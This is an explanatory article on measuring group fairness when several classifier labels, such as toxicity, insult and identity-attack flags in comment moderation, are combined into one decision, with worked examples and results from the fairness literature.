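# Group fairness when several labels are combined into one decision

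## Several labels, one decision, many groups

Group fairness is a set of statistical requirements on automated decisions. Each requires a certain rate, such as the share of loan applicants a model turns down, to be about equal for different groups of people. Researchers designed most of these requirements for a single yes-or-no prediction. Many working systems combine several such predictions about one input into a decision, which makes it less clear which rate should be equal.

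Atwood, Tian and colleagues (2022) give the example of a comment forum in *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification*. The forum's software predicts whether each comment is toxic, whether it is insulting and whether it attacks someone's identity, and the forum hides the comment if any of the three predictions is positive. The commenter only cares whether the comment stays up, but an error in any of the three predictions can change that outcome.

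### From several labels to one decision

The forum's task is multi-label prediction, which means predicting several yes-or-no labels for the same input, any number of which, including none, may be true. A slur, for example, can be toxic, insulting and an identity attack at once. In multi-class prediction, the model chooses exactly one of several classes, as when a bank places an applicant in a credit tier or a hospital assigns a triage level. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) give both examples in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, where they argue that fairness research has focused too much on binary decisions. The experiments in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) cover harmful-content detection first as a multi-class task and then as a multi-label one, because a post can be both toxic and negative.

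T is the number of labels. For each label t from 1 to T, yₜ is the truth (1 if the label applies, 0 if not) and ŷₜ is the prediction. The classifier that produces ŷₜ is called a component classifier, and it may be a separate program or one output of a shared network. A label set is one combination of labels, such as "toxic and insulting, but not an identity attack". There are 2ᵀ possible label sets, so the forum has eight. The overall decision ŷ is the single outcome that the system computes from the component predictions.

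The forum uses the OR rule, under which the overall decision is positive if at least one component prediction is positive:

ŷ = maxₜ ŷₜ = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − ŷₜ)

The sign ∏ₜ means "multiply over all T labels". The forum hides the comment for seven of the eight label sets and leaves it up only when all three labels are negative. Atwood and colleagues combine the true labels the same way, with y = maxₜ yₜ, so a comment counts as harmless only if none of its three labels applies.

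Under the AND rule, every component has to be positive:

ŷ = minₜ ŷₜ = ∏ₜ ŷₜ

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) illustrates both rules with university admissions. A student gets into college if at least one college accepts her, which is an OR. To attend, she needs both a place and enough financial aid, which is an AND, so whether she can attend any college is an OR of ANDs. Moderation is the reverse case, because a commenter has to avoid every flag, while a student needs only one acceptance. An OR over flags is equivalent to an AND over clearances. Dwork and Ilvento mention this case in a footnote, under the name NOR fairness.

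If component t fires on an input with probability pₜ, and the components fire independently, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − pₜ). Three classifiers that each misfire on 5% of harmless comments would then hide about 14.3% of them. Industry systems often have more components. Atwood and colleagues also worked on a commercial policy filter with between 10 and 1,000 rules and a classifier for each. If 100 rules each misfired independently on 0.1% of acceptable items, together they would remove about 9.5% of those items. But comment classifiers probably don't fire independently, since many insulting comments are also toxic. The separate rates then don't determine the overall rate, which also depends on how often each combination of predictions occurs (the joint distribution). This is why components that are each fair can produce an unfair combined decision.

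Recommender systems often combine scores instead of yes-or-no answers, by multiplying them:

f(x) = ∏ₜ fₜ(x)

Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, give the example of a service that ranks books by the predicted chance of a click times the rating it expects from a reader who clicks. The rating is included because ranking by clicks alone would reward clickbait. In their toy numbers, a book with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.06 and outranks one with scores of 0.4 and 0.1, which gets 0.04. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so results about multiplied scores carry over to systems that add scores. If every score is 0 or 1, the product is the AND rule.

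### The OR rule in current moderation tools

The design in the textbook forum example is in use today. DuoGuard, an open-weight classifier released in 2025 to screen messages to and from chatbots, produces twelve probabilities for each text, one per risk category. The categories include violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. For a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", its model card recommends comparing the largest of the twelve probabilities with a threshold, such as 0.5. The largest exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one does, so this is the OR rule with T = 12. The training also matches the multi-label definition. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) added up a separate yes-or-no loss for each of the twelve classes. They let a harmful text carry several labels and gave safe text a row of twelve zeros.

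OpenAI's moderation service gives each of thirteen categories its own score and flag, then combines the flags with an OR. *Moderations*, the service's reference page, defines the overall field "flagged" as "Whether any of the below categories are flagged." OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives an example output for a still from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. Only the violence flag is true, but that is enough to make the overall flag true. Customers decide how to act on the result. OpenAI advises developers to start from the overall flag for a first-pass decision, but to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic order to block.

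Some platforms attach a consequence to each label. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the default moderation of the social network Bluesky, where each label by default hides the post, shows a warning first, or only displays a badge. Users can change these settings. The decision to hide is still an OR, since a post is hidden if it has any label the user has set to "hide", but the overall decision for the same post can differ between users.

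### The basic criteria, from one table of counts

Suppose the forum applies its OR rule to 2,000 comments, half of which mention a particular religion. Comment datasets usually group comments by whom they mention, not by who wrote them. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Mentions the religion | Does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, hidden | 80 | 160 |
| Harmful, left up | 20 | 40 |
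| Harmless, hidden | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless, left up | 810 | 790 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the system predicts positive. For the forum, this is the share of harmful comments that the system hides. The rate is 80% in both groups (80/100 in the first and 160/200 in the second). It can be far lower in deployed systems. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found that the service had labelled only 22.2% of those they judged harmful.

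The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system predicts to be positive. The forum hides 90 of the 900 harmless comments that mention the religion (10%) and 10 of the 800 harmless comments that don't (1.25%).

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. With Ŷ for the overall decision and G for the group, this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

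The forum hides 170 of 1,000 comments in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this criterion, and the table supports both. Groups can have the same percentage of comments hidden and still be treated very differently. In the first group, 90 of the 170 hidden comments were harmless, compared with 10 of the 170 in the second. A perfect classifier would also violate demographic parity, because it would hide only the harmful comments, which make up 10% of the first group and 20% of the second.

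Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which compares groups only among cases with the same true label Y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Groups must have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). A classifier that makes no errors always meets both conditions. The forum meets the first, since the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but fails the second, since the false positive rates are 10% and 1.25%.

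Equal opportunity keeps only half of equalized odds, so it matters which outcome is labelled Y = 1. Hardt and colleagues had loans and college places in mind, where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome. They required equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. In moderation, where Y = 1 means a harmful comment, the forum would pass the same test because both true positive rates are 80%, although a harmless comment that mentions the religion is eight times as likely to be removed as one that does not.

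The formula goes wrong because in moderation Y = 1 means "harmful", and the favourable outcome is being left alone. The people who deserve that outcome are the authors of harmless comments, the cases with Y = 0. Their chance of getting it is P(Ŷ = 0 | G, Y = 0), which is one minus the false positive rate: 90% in the first group and 98.75% in the second. These chances are equal exactly when the false positive rates are. The underlying idea, equal error rates among the cases that deserve the favourable outcome, stays the same, and in moderation it becomes

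P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = 0).

Atwood and colleagues adopt this definition and report violations as a difference (8.75 percentage points for the forum) or a ratio (8). Terminology varies, and Grazioso and colleagues use "equal opportunity" only for equality of true positive rates and call equality of false positive rates "predictive equality".

Equal opportunity in this form does not limit how many harmful comments a classifier misses. If a classifier missed more of the abuse aimed at one religion than at another, the people targeted would be harmed, but the disparity would violate only equalized odds. Both criteria also assume that the labels used as ground truth are correct. If annotators tend to mark blunt but harmless comments about one group as toxic, hiding those comments no longer counts as an error, and the measured gap shrinks.

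### Three meanings of "many groups"

The table has two groups. In papers, fairness for many groups can mean three different things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The simplest case is a single attribute with several values, where each person has exactly one. A dataset on reoffending might record ethnicity this way. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) criticises earlier methods for reducing ethnicity to Caucasian and non-Caucasian. Merging groups this way can hide differences between them. If two groups have equal numbers of harmless cases and false positive rates of 2% and 10%, the merged group has a rate of 6%, and comparing it with a third group at 6% shows no gap. Grazioso and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping every value and reporting the largest difference between any two groups.

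Another meaning is several overlapping attributes, each checked separately. Atwood and colleagues ran their public experiment on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with crowd-sourced labels, and used four memberships: Black, gay or lesbian, female, and transgender. They measured the gap for each membership on its own, so a comment about a Black woman entered two of the four comparisons. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) calls this "independent group fairness". A single attribute such as religion can also define overlapping groups, because one comment can mention several religions. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) treats the religions in Civil Comments this way.

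The most demanding meaning covers intersectional subgroups, people who share two or more group memberships, such as Black women. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use a small example to show why checking each attribute separately can miss disparities between these subgroups. Suppose a population is split evenly and independently by race (Black or white) and gender (male or female), and a classifier gives positive results only to Black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive result, so the separate checks pass, but the rate is 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women. Conversely, if all the intersections have exactly equal rates, each attribute taken alone does too, because the rate for a whole group, such as women, is an average over its subgroups.

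The number of subgroups grows quickly when groups are intersected. Four yes-or-no memberships divide a population into 2⁴ = 16 non-overlapping cells, and ten give 1,024. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* instead takes every non-empty combination of groups and includes all comments that mention at least those groups, so a comment about Christianity, Judaism and Islam also counts towards "Christianity and Judaism". Under either count, some combinations are rare, and a false positive rate from a dozen harmless comments is mostly noise. That paper therefore reports a weighted measure that is less sensitive to small subgroups. Atwood and colleagues left out intersections because very few of their examples carried more than one group label.

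Checking each label separately also multiplies the number of comparisons by the number of labels. Three labels and four overlapping groups require twelve comparisons, or forty-five if one checks all fifteen non-empty combinations of those groups.

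## How multi-label fairness is turned into single-label fairness

A criterion such as equal opportunity compares one rate between groups, but a system with three labels can produce eight outputs for each comment. Researchers therefore usually turn the multi-label problem into single-label problems, for which definitions and software already exist. They may check each label separately, check only the overall decision, treat each combination of labels as its own class, or merge the per-label results into one score.

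The made-up forum in the previous section hid 90 of the 900 harmless comments that mention a religion. Suppose its three component classifiers produced those errors as follows.

| Predicted label set | Harmless comments |
|---|---|
| None (left up) | 810 |
| Toxic only | 35 |
| Insulting only | 18 |
| Identity attack only | 15 |
| Toxic and insulting | 10 |
| Toxic and identity attack | 4 |
| Insulting and identity attack | 3 |
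| All three | 5 |

### One problem per label

The per-label reduction splits a dataset with T label columns into T datasets, each with the same inputs and a single label column. Each dataset gets its own classifier. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) describes this method, called binary relevance, as a typical baseline in multi-label research.

A fairness check of the same kind computes one rate per label and group. Adding up the rows of the table gives 54 comments flagged as toxic (6%), 36 as insulting (4%) and 27 as identity attacks (3%). These totals don't show which flags were on the same comment. The 117 flags led to 90 hidden comments, but the same three totals could have led to any number from 54 to 117.

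Atwood and colleagues write equal opportunity for a single label as

P(Ŷₜ = 1 | G = a, Yₜ = 0) = P(Ŷₜ = 1 | G = b, Yₜ = 0) for every label t.

The per-label definition conditions on Yₜ = 0, whereas the overall criterion conditions on Y = 0, so the two count different comments. A comment that is toxic but not insulting is a negative case for the insult classifier. If that classifier flags it, the comment counts as a false positive in the per-label check, even though the forum was right to hide it. A full per-label check would therefore add some harmful comments to the 900 harmless ones, and the added comments would differ for each label.

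Developers can split the problem by label in training, in evaluation or in both. For example, a network shared across labels can learn that insults are often toxic, but auditors who compare groups one label at a time won't see how its errors on different labels overlap.

### One problem for the overall decision

The overall-decision reduction merges the label columns with the OR rule and compares groups on the result. For the harmless comments in the table, this gives one figure, 90 out of 900, or 10%. That figure doesn't show which component classifier fired, so an auditor who finds a gap between groups can't tell from it which one to repair.

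Developers can keep the component classifiers and merge only their outputs, or train a single classifier on the merged label. Atwood and colleagues call the second option "direct remediation". A classifier trained this way makes no component predictions, so nobody can check them later.

Grazioso and colleagues draw the same distinction for multi-class prediction. "Target binarization" merges the classes before training, while "prediction binarization" trains on the original classes and merges them only for the fairness check. They are more critical of merging before training because it changes the task. The classifier has to learn one mixed category, and merging can leave some groups even less represented.

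### One class per label set

The label powerset turns every label set into one class of a multi-class problem. The forum's three labels become eight classes, from "none" to "all three". With Ŝ for the predicted label set, demographic parity becomes

P(Ŝ = s | G = a) = P(Ŝ = s | G = b) for every label set s.

This keeps all eight counts in the table, and an auditor can add them up to recover the per-label totals and the overall decision. But it ignores the overlap between label sets, so "toxic and insulting" and "all three" become unrelated classes although they share two labels. Loza Mencía, Kulessa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* that a classifier trained this way also can't predict a label set that never occurred in its training data.

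### How many numbers survive

Within one group, the joint distribution assigns a probability to each of the 2ᵀ label sets. These probabilities must add up to 1, so 2ᵀ − 1 of them are free to vary. The per-label reduction keeps T numbers, and the overall decision keeps one.

| Numbers kept per group | Formula | T = 3 | T = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label powerset | 2ᵀ − 1 | 7 | 16,383 |
| Per-label reduction | T | 3 | 14 |
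| Overall-decision reduction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two labels, the per-label and overall checks together give an auditor all three numbers needed to determine the joint distribution. With three labels, they give four of the seven numbers needed, and with fourteen labels, 15 of 16,383.

These counts apply to demographic parity, which ignores the true labels. Equalized odds over whole label sets requires a separate distribution of predictions for each true label set, which takes 2ᵀ(2ᵀ − 1) numbers per group. This is 56 numbers for three labels and about 268 million for fourteen.

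No dataset can fill that many cells. Loza Mencía and colleagues list the sizes of eleven standard multi-label datasets, including one called yeast that has 14 labels and 2,417 examples. Only 198 of its 16,384 possible label sets occur, or about 1.2%. Each of those 198 has about twelve examples on average, or six per group if there are two groups of equal size. Another dataset, CAL500, has 174 labels and 502 examples, and no two examples have the same label set, so any rate computed for one label set would be based on a single example.

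The powerset is easier to use when there are few labels. The scene dataset has six labels, and its 2,407 examples cover 15 of the 64 possible label sets, an average of 160 examples for each set that occurs. A forum with three labels and plenty of data could therefore realistically use the powerset, though rare combinations will still be a problem. *SimFair* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this scarcity by pooling examples with similar label sets.

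### Classifier chains

Classifier chains offer a way to model the joint distribution without a class for every label set. In the forum, the first classifier would predict from the comment whether it is toxic. The second would receive the comment and the toxicity prediction and decide whether it is insulting, and the third would receive both earlier predictions. The method rests on the chain rule of probability:

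P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

The rule is exact for any order of the labels. With perfect probabilities, T classifiers would thus represent the whole joint distribution.

In practice a chain loses some of this, because the usual version decides each label in turn and never revises it, so it can miss the most probable label set. Read and colleagues give an example with three labels in which the chain predicts (1, 0, 1), which has a probability of 0.268, although (0, 1, 0) has a probability of 0.288. Comparing all 2ᵀ combinations would avoid the mistake, but Loza Mencía and colleagues report that this is feasible only up to about 15 labels. The order of the labels also matters when the probabilities are estimates, and six labels can be arranged in 720 ways.

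Errors early in the chain can spread to later classifiers, which may affect fairness. If the toxicity classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about one religion, the insult classifier receives those false flags as input and may repeat the error for the same group.

Chains are a way of making predictions, so they don't determine how to compare groups. A forum that used one would still have to choose whether to compare groups by per-label rates, the overall rate or rates for whole label sets.

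### Merging the gaps into one score

The remaining reduction combines the gaps from the per-label check into one number. Suppose that, among the forum's 800 harmless comments that don't mention the religion, the classifiers flag 6 as toxic, 4 as insulting and 2 as identity attacks, with enough overlap that 10 comments are hidden. The gaps between the groups are 5.25, 3.5 and 2.75 percentage points, so their average is 3.83 and their maximum is 5.25. The average doesn't show whether one label is much worse than the others, and the maximum doesn't show how large the other gaps are. Both also lack the information that the per-label check discarded, and in this example both are well below the 8.75-point gap in the overall decision.

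Multi-class research relies heavily on scores like these. Dentcheva and Tian (2026) report in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* that the standard practice is to compute a rate for each class and group, treating that class as "positive" and all others as "negative". Some researchers then take the largest difference between groups for each class and average it over the classes, while others average the differences over both groups and classes. One attraction is that with two classes and two groups, the result is the familiar binary measure.

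Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *FairMT*, also evaluate multi-class tasks one class against the rest, but they reject plain averages because small gaps can mask severe ones. FairMT is a training method for models that perform several tasks at once. It gives each task a violation score ψₜ, which grows with the distance between the worst-served and the best-served group. It then chooses weights wₜ, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise

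Σₜ wₜψₜ − (μ/2) Σₜ wₜ².

The first term favours putting all the weight on the task with the worst violation, and the second favours spreading it out. Take three tasks with scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10. With μ = 0.05, the third task gets all the weight, as it would if we took the maximum score. With μ = 1, the weights are about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.39, which is close to weighting the tasks equally.

Hu and colleagues tested FairMT on face images, emotion data and Civil Comments. On Civil Comments, a standard multi-task method with no fairness term had a 27.9-point gap in true positive rates between religion groups. Constraining the average gap reduced this to 14.8 points, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 75.1%. FairMT reduced the gap to 6.0 points with 83.8% accuracy. This is encouraging for worst-case weighting, but FairMT also differs from the averaging method in other ways, such as penalising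 only the groups that lag behind, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights.

The error introduced by reducing multi-class fairness to single-class checks depends on which classes the auditor checks and how they combine the results. Grazioso and colleagues compared one-class-against-the-rest checks with full multi-class measures on two datasets and found that the checks mostly understated disparities, by up to about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test they sorted people into three classes by income and education and compared men with women. The demographic parity gaps for the three classes were 0.05, 0.32 and 0.27, and the full multi-class measure was 0.32, because it is defined as the largest of the three. Checking only the first class would have missed most of this disparity, but checking all three and taking the largest gap gives the same result as the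 full measure.

For equalized odds, separate checks can give smaller gaps than the full measure. On data about students who drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, the three separate checks gave gaps of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.40, while the full measure gave 0.61. Some of that difference comes from averaging, because the full measure takes its maximum within each of ten test splits before the results are averaged. But the separate checks also lose information, because they treat a future dropout who is predicted to graduate the same as one who is predicted to stay enrolled.

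### Why practitioners reduce the problem

Researchers often turn multi-label fairness into single-label fairness because the available tools leave them little choice. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a week researchers spent on a fairness problem from the payments company Mastercard. They had synthetic data on one million customers, with nine labels that each showed whether a customer would start spending in a particular industry within three months. Gender, age and ethnicity together defined 24 intersectional subgroups.

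The researchers found that they could not apply existing fairness methods to a multi-label classifier, so they retrained a separate classifier for each label and made each one fair by itself, using a standard algorithm called exponentiated gradient. But they had concluded from their own data analysis that a model should consider the labels jointly, because the two most common labels had a correlation of about −0.3.

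In one attempt, they avoided the split by training a neural network on all nine labels at once, together with a second network that predicted customers' gender or ethnicity from the full set of predicted probabilities. The first network was trained to make this prediction harder. Because the second network used all nine outputs together, it could in principle detect differences in how they combined. Joint methods were therefore possible, but the ready-made software worked on one label at a time.

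With nine labels and 24 subgroups, each fairness measure has 216 values. The Alan Turing Institute group did not settle how to combine these into a single number, but suggested options including weighted averages, medians and asking Mastercard to rank the industries by importance.

Companies also handle fairness one label at a time because of how they organise their work. Wang and colleagues describe recommender systems in which one team predicts clicks, another predicts ratings and a third predicts the quality of items. Each team can test and retrain its own model, but none of them controls the final ranking. Atwood and colleagues give a technical reason. Training adjusts a model in small steps, which requires an output that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and an OR over yes-or-no predictions doesn't. Working on each label separately avoids both problems, even though Dwork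 and Ilvento showed that fair components can form an unfair system.

Data are also scarce, often because group information is missing. Atwood and colleagues note that far fewer examples come with group labels than without. Splitting those few examples by label set soon leaves almost none in each subset. Per-label checks make better use of them because every comment that lacks a given label counts as a negative case for that label, whereas the overall check can count only those that lack every label.

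The law doesn't currently push developers towards a finer assessment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but Grazioso and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which fairness measure or set of outcomes to use. A provider could formally meet the requirement by assessing a system as if its decisions were yes-or-no, even when they are more complicated.

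## What label-by-label checks miss

Each component classifier on a forum can have equal false positive rates for two groups, and the forum can still hide harmless comments about one group much more often. This can happen when the classifiers make their mistakes on the same comments for one group but on different comments for the other. It can also happen because a label's false positive rate covers every comment that lacks that label, including comments that are harmful for some other reason.

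### Errors that overlap in one group and not in the other

Suppose the forum has only two classifiers, for toxicity and insults, and each wrongly flags 10% of the harmless comments in both groups.

| Of 1,000 harmless comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as toxic | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged as insulting | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged as both | 100 | 0 |
| Hidden | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |

Both classifiers flag the same comments about group A, but they flag different comments about group B. Both per-label gaps are zero, yet a harmless comment about group B is twice as likely to be removed as one about group A.

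The general case follows from inclusion–exclusion, the rule for counting the members of overlapping sets. For two classifiers with false positive rates p₁ and p₂ on the harmless comments,

P(hidden) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both flag).

If p₁ and p₂ are the same in both groups, they cancel when we subtract one group's rate from the other's, leaving only the difference in overlap.

With more labels, adding up the rates counts a comment once for every flag, although the forum can hide it only once. A comment with N flags therefore has N − 1 surplus flags, and

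P(hidden) = Σₜ pₜ − (average number of surplus flags per harmless comment).

In the previous section's table, 117 flags led to only 90 hidden comments because 17 comments had one surplus flag and five had two, for a total of 27 surplus flags. When each label's rate is equal across groups, the sum Σₜ pₜ is also equal, so the gap between the groups under the OR rule equals the difference in their surplus flags per comment.

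Pairwise overlaps give an upper limit on this gap. N flags form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is never fewer than N − 1, so a group's average surplus is at most

O = Σₛ<ₜ P(classifiers s and t both flag a harmless comment).

The surplus can't be negative, so the gap between groups a and b is at most the larger of Oₐ and O_b. If harmless comments rarely get more than one flag in either group, equal per-label rates guarantee a small overall gap.

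The possible gap grows with the number of labels. With ten labels, each with a 2% false positive rate in both groups, it can reach 18 percentage points. If all ten classifiers flag the same harmless comments in one group, the forum hides 2% of that group's harmless comments. If no two classifiers flag the same harmless comment in the other group, the forum hides 20%. The gap can't be larger, because the overall rate is at least the highest per-label rate and at most the sum of the per-label rates. The pairwise limit is very loose here, allowing a gap of 90 points because ten flags form 45 pairs.

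Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, derived the two-classifier result in terms of correlation. They considered two lenders and borrowers who need only one loan, so a borrower who deserves a loan goes without only if both lenders refuse. If the lenders wrongly refuse shares β₁ and β₂ of the deserving borrowers in each group, the gap between the groups is

σ₁σ₂ |ρₐ − ρ_b|, where σᵢ = √(βᵢ(1 − βᵢ))

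and ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about deserving borrowers in a group. The formula also works for wrongful flags if β is the false positive rate. With two rates of 10%, σ₁σ₂ is 0.09. The correlation is 1 where the errors coincide and −1/9 where they never do, which gives the 10-point gap in the table. No two classifiers with these rates could produce a larger one.

They give a plausible reason why correlations might differ between groups. Two lenders with plenty of data on one group might each train their own model for it, but buy the same outside model for a group they know little about. Suppose every model wrongly refuses 10% of deserving borrowers, and the lenders' own models err independently. Then both lenders refuse 1% of deserving borrowers in the first group and 10% in the second. In moderation, shared errors instead help a group, because the mistaken flags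 fall on fewer comments.

The number of classifiers applied to each case also matters. Gradwohl and colleagues also consider lenders that serve different people. Suppose everyone in one group can apply to both lenders, but each person in the other can apply to only one. If the lenders' errors are independent and each has a 10% error rate, 1% of the first group and 10% of the second again end up without a loan. Dwork and Ilvento make the same point about students who can afford to apply to more colleges. A forum could have this problem if some of its classifiers worked only on English text.

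The overall gap depends on how the components' decisions overlap, so making each component fairer can make the combination less fair. Gradwohl and colleagues give an example in which two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of deserving borrowers in one group and 20% in the other. In the first group, they refuse the same people. In the second, only half of the people one lender refuses are also refused by the other. As a result, 10% of deserving borrowers in each group get no loan, so the combination is fair even though neither lender is fair by itself.

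Each lender then repairs its model by overturning half of its refusals in the second group at random. Both now have 10% error rates in both groups. But a borrower in the second group whom both lenders had refused now goes without a loan only if neither lender overturns its refusal. If the lenders act independently, the chance of that is one in four, so the share without a loan falls to 2.5% in the second group, while it stays at 10% in the first. No deserving borrower has lost a loan, but the gap between the groups has grown from zero to 7.5 percentage points. This is why Dwork and Ilvento warn that testing components separately cannot show whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

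Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often such repairs widen the combined gap, using about 890,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The public data contain no demographic information, so the researchers compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. In three experiments, two simple models competed for the same borrowers, and the researchers repaired each model with standard fairness software. With 300 training examples, the combined gap grew after the repairs in about 78% of runs. With 100,000 examples, it grew in 30.0%, 15.6% and 17.4% of runs in the three experiments.

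These percentages don't show how much the gap grew, and the increase may often have been very small. In one run described in detail, the lenders' own gaps fell from 0.60 to 0.40 points and from 3.43 to 0.99, while the combined gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44. Almost any change will widen a gap that starts so close to zero.

### Rates that count the wrong comments

The second failure can occur even if only one classifier makes mistakes. Suppose each group has 1,000 comments that aren't insulting, though some may be toxic, and the insult classifier flags 100 of each group's 1,000.

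| Comments that are not insulting | Group A: flagged as insulting | Group B: flagged as insulting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless on every label | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Toxic | 80 of 200 (40%) | none exist |
| Total | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

If the toxicity classifier is perfect, both groups have the same false positive rates, 10% for insults and 0% for toxicity. But the forum hides 2.5% of the harmless comments about group A and 10% of those about group B. The 80 mistaken insult flags on toxic comments about group A don't change what users see, because the forum hides those comments for toxicity anyway. They only raise group A's false positive rate for insults to match group B's.

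Let w be the share of a label's negative cases that are harmless on every label, h the rate at which the classifier flags those cases, and k the rate at which it flags the rest. Then

per-label false positive rate = w·h + (1 − w)·k.

For group A this is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%. The per-label rate differs from h, the rate that matters to people who write harmless comments, by (1 − w)|k − h|, which is at most 1 − w. If only 2% of the non-insulting comments carry another label, the error is at most two percentage points, but that is still large if the classifier flags only 1% of harmless comments. The error is likely to be largest for closely related labels, because an insult classifier will probably wrongly flag non-insulting toxic comments more often than harmless ones.

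The same mechanism can produce false alarms. If the insult classifier flagged 10% of the harmless comments in both groups, but also 40% of the toxic ones in group A, the per-label rates would be 16% and 10%. A team might then try to close a gap that doesn't affect which comments stay up. The gap would matter on a platform such as Bluesky, where each label can have its own consequence.

An auditor can avoid this failure by testing every classifier only on comments that are harmless on all labels, which is how Atwood and colleagues define a per-label criterion. This test would reveal the difference between 2.5% and 10% in the table, but it would not help with the overlap example, where every comment was already harmless.

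A related problem affects systems in which a model decides some cases and passes the rest to a human expert. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example in which the model and the expert each satisfy equal opportunity, but every way of dividing the cases between them that is more than 50% accurate violates it. The model and the expert are each fair on average over all cases, but each decides only some of them in the combined system.

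### Individual fairness and the OR rule

Dwork and Ilvento showed that combining components can also break individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. The definition starts from a distance D(u, v) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If a classifier accepts person u with probability pᵤ, it is individually fair when

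|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v) for every pair of people.

OR fairness applies the same test to xᵤ, the chance that at least one of several independent classifiers accepts u. It requires |xᵤ − xᵥ| ≤ D(u, v) for every pair u and v.

Their Theorem 2 concerns any task whose distances are not all 0 or 1. For every such task, there are individually fair classifiers whose combination violates OR fairness, even if every classifier considers every person. The proof uses two copies of one classifier and picks two people whose acceptance probabilities differ by exactly D(u, v) and add up to less than 1. With pᵤ the larger probability,

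xᵤ − xᵥ = (pᵤ − pᵥ)(2 − pᵤ − pᵥ).

The second factor is greater than 1, so the two people are further apart than D(u, v) allows. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, the chances of at least one acceptance are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the difference grows from 0.49 to 0.73.

Adding more classifiers eventually narrows the gap between the two people's chances, because both approach 1. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the violation occurs with two to eight classifiers. This range matters for college admissions because Dwork and Ilvento expect students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges.

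False positive probabilities in moderation are usually much lower, so the difference can keep growing over more labels. Suppose ten independent classifiers each flag one harmless comment with probability 1% and another with probability 2%. A forum that hides any comment with at least one flag will hide the first with probability 9.6% and the second with probability 18.3%, so the one-point difference grows to 8.7 points.

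Theorem 2 rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real systems fail. Dwork and Ilvento also found conditions under which fair components combine safely.

Their example for group fairness involves students with the same qualifications. In group B, every student has a 0.75 chance of acceptance at any one college. In group A, half of the students are certain to get in and the other half have a chance of 0.5, so the average is also 0.75. If everyone applies twice, the share with at least one place is

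- 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 in group B
- (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875 in group A.

This is another example of the overlap failure. The two decisions about any one student are independent, but in group A all the refusals fall on the same half of the students. When one classifier is applied twice, the share of a group refused both times is the square of the group's average refusal rate plus the variance of its members' refusal rates. That variance is 0.0625 in group A and zero in group B, which accounts for the whole gap. A per-label check compares only averages, so it can't detect that refusal rates vary more within one group than within the other.

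Dwork and Ilvento are wary of reading too much into this gap. No two students' chances of getting a place are further apart after two applications than after one, and the largest difference has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.25. A college could restore parity by treating everyone in group A alike, but it would have to ignore useful information about them. Dwork and Ilvento describe this as satisfying a technicality. Still, 12.5% of group A would end up without a place, compared with 6.25% of group B, so anyone who cares how many people from each group go to college would have reason to object.

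### Tasks that compete for one slot

Components can also affect each other when a system can act on only one of them. Dwork and Ilvento's main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. A job advertiser and a seller of household goods each decide whether to bid on a user, and each decides fairly according to a distance measure suited to its own product. If both bid, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner. The combined system should show job ads at similar rates to people who are similar as job candidates, and household ads at similar rates to people who are similar as shoppers.

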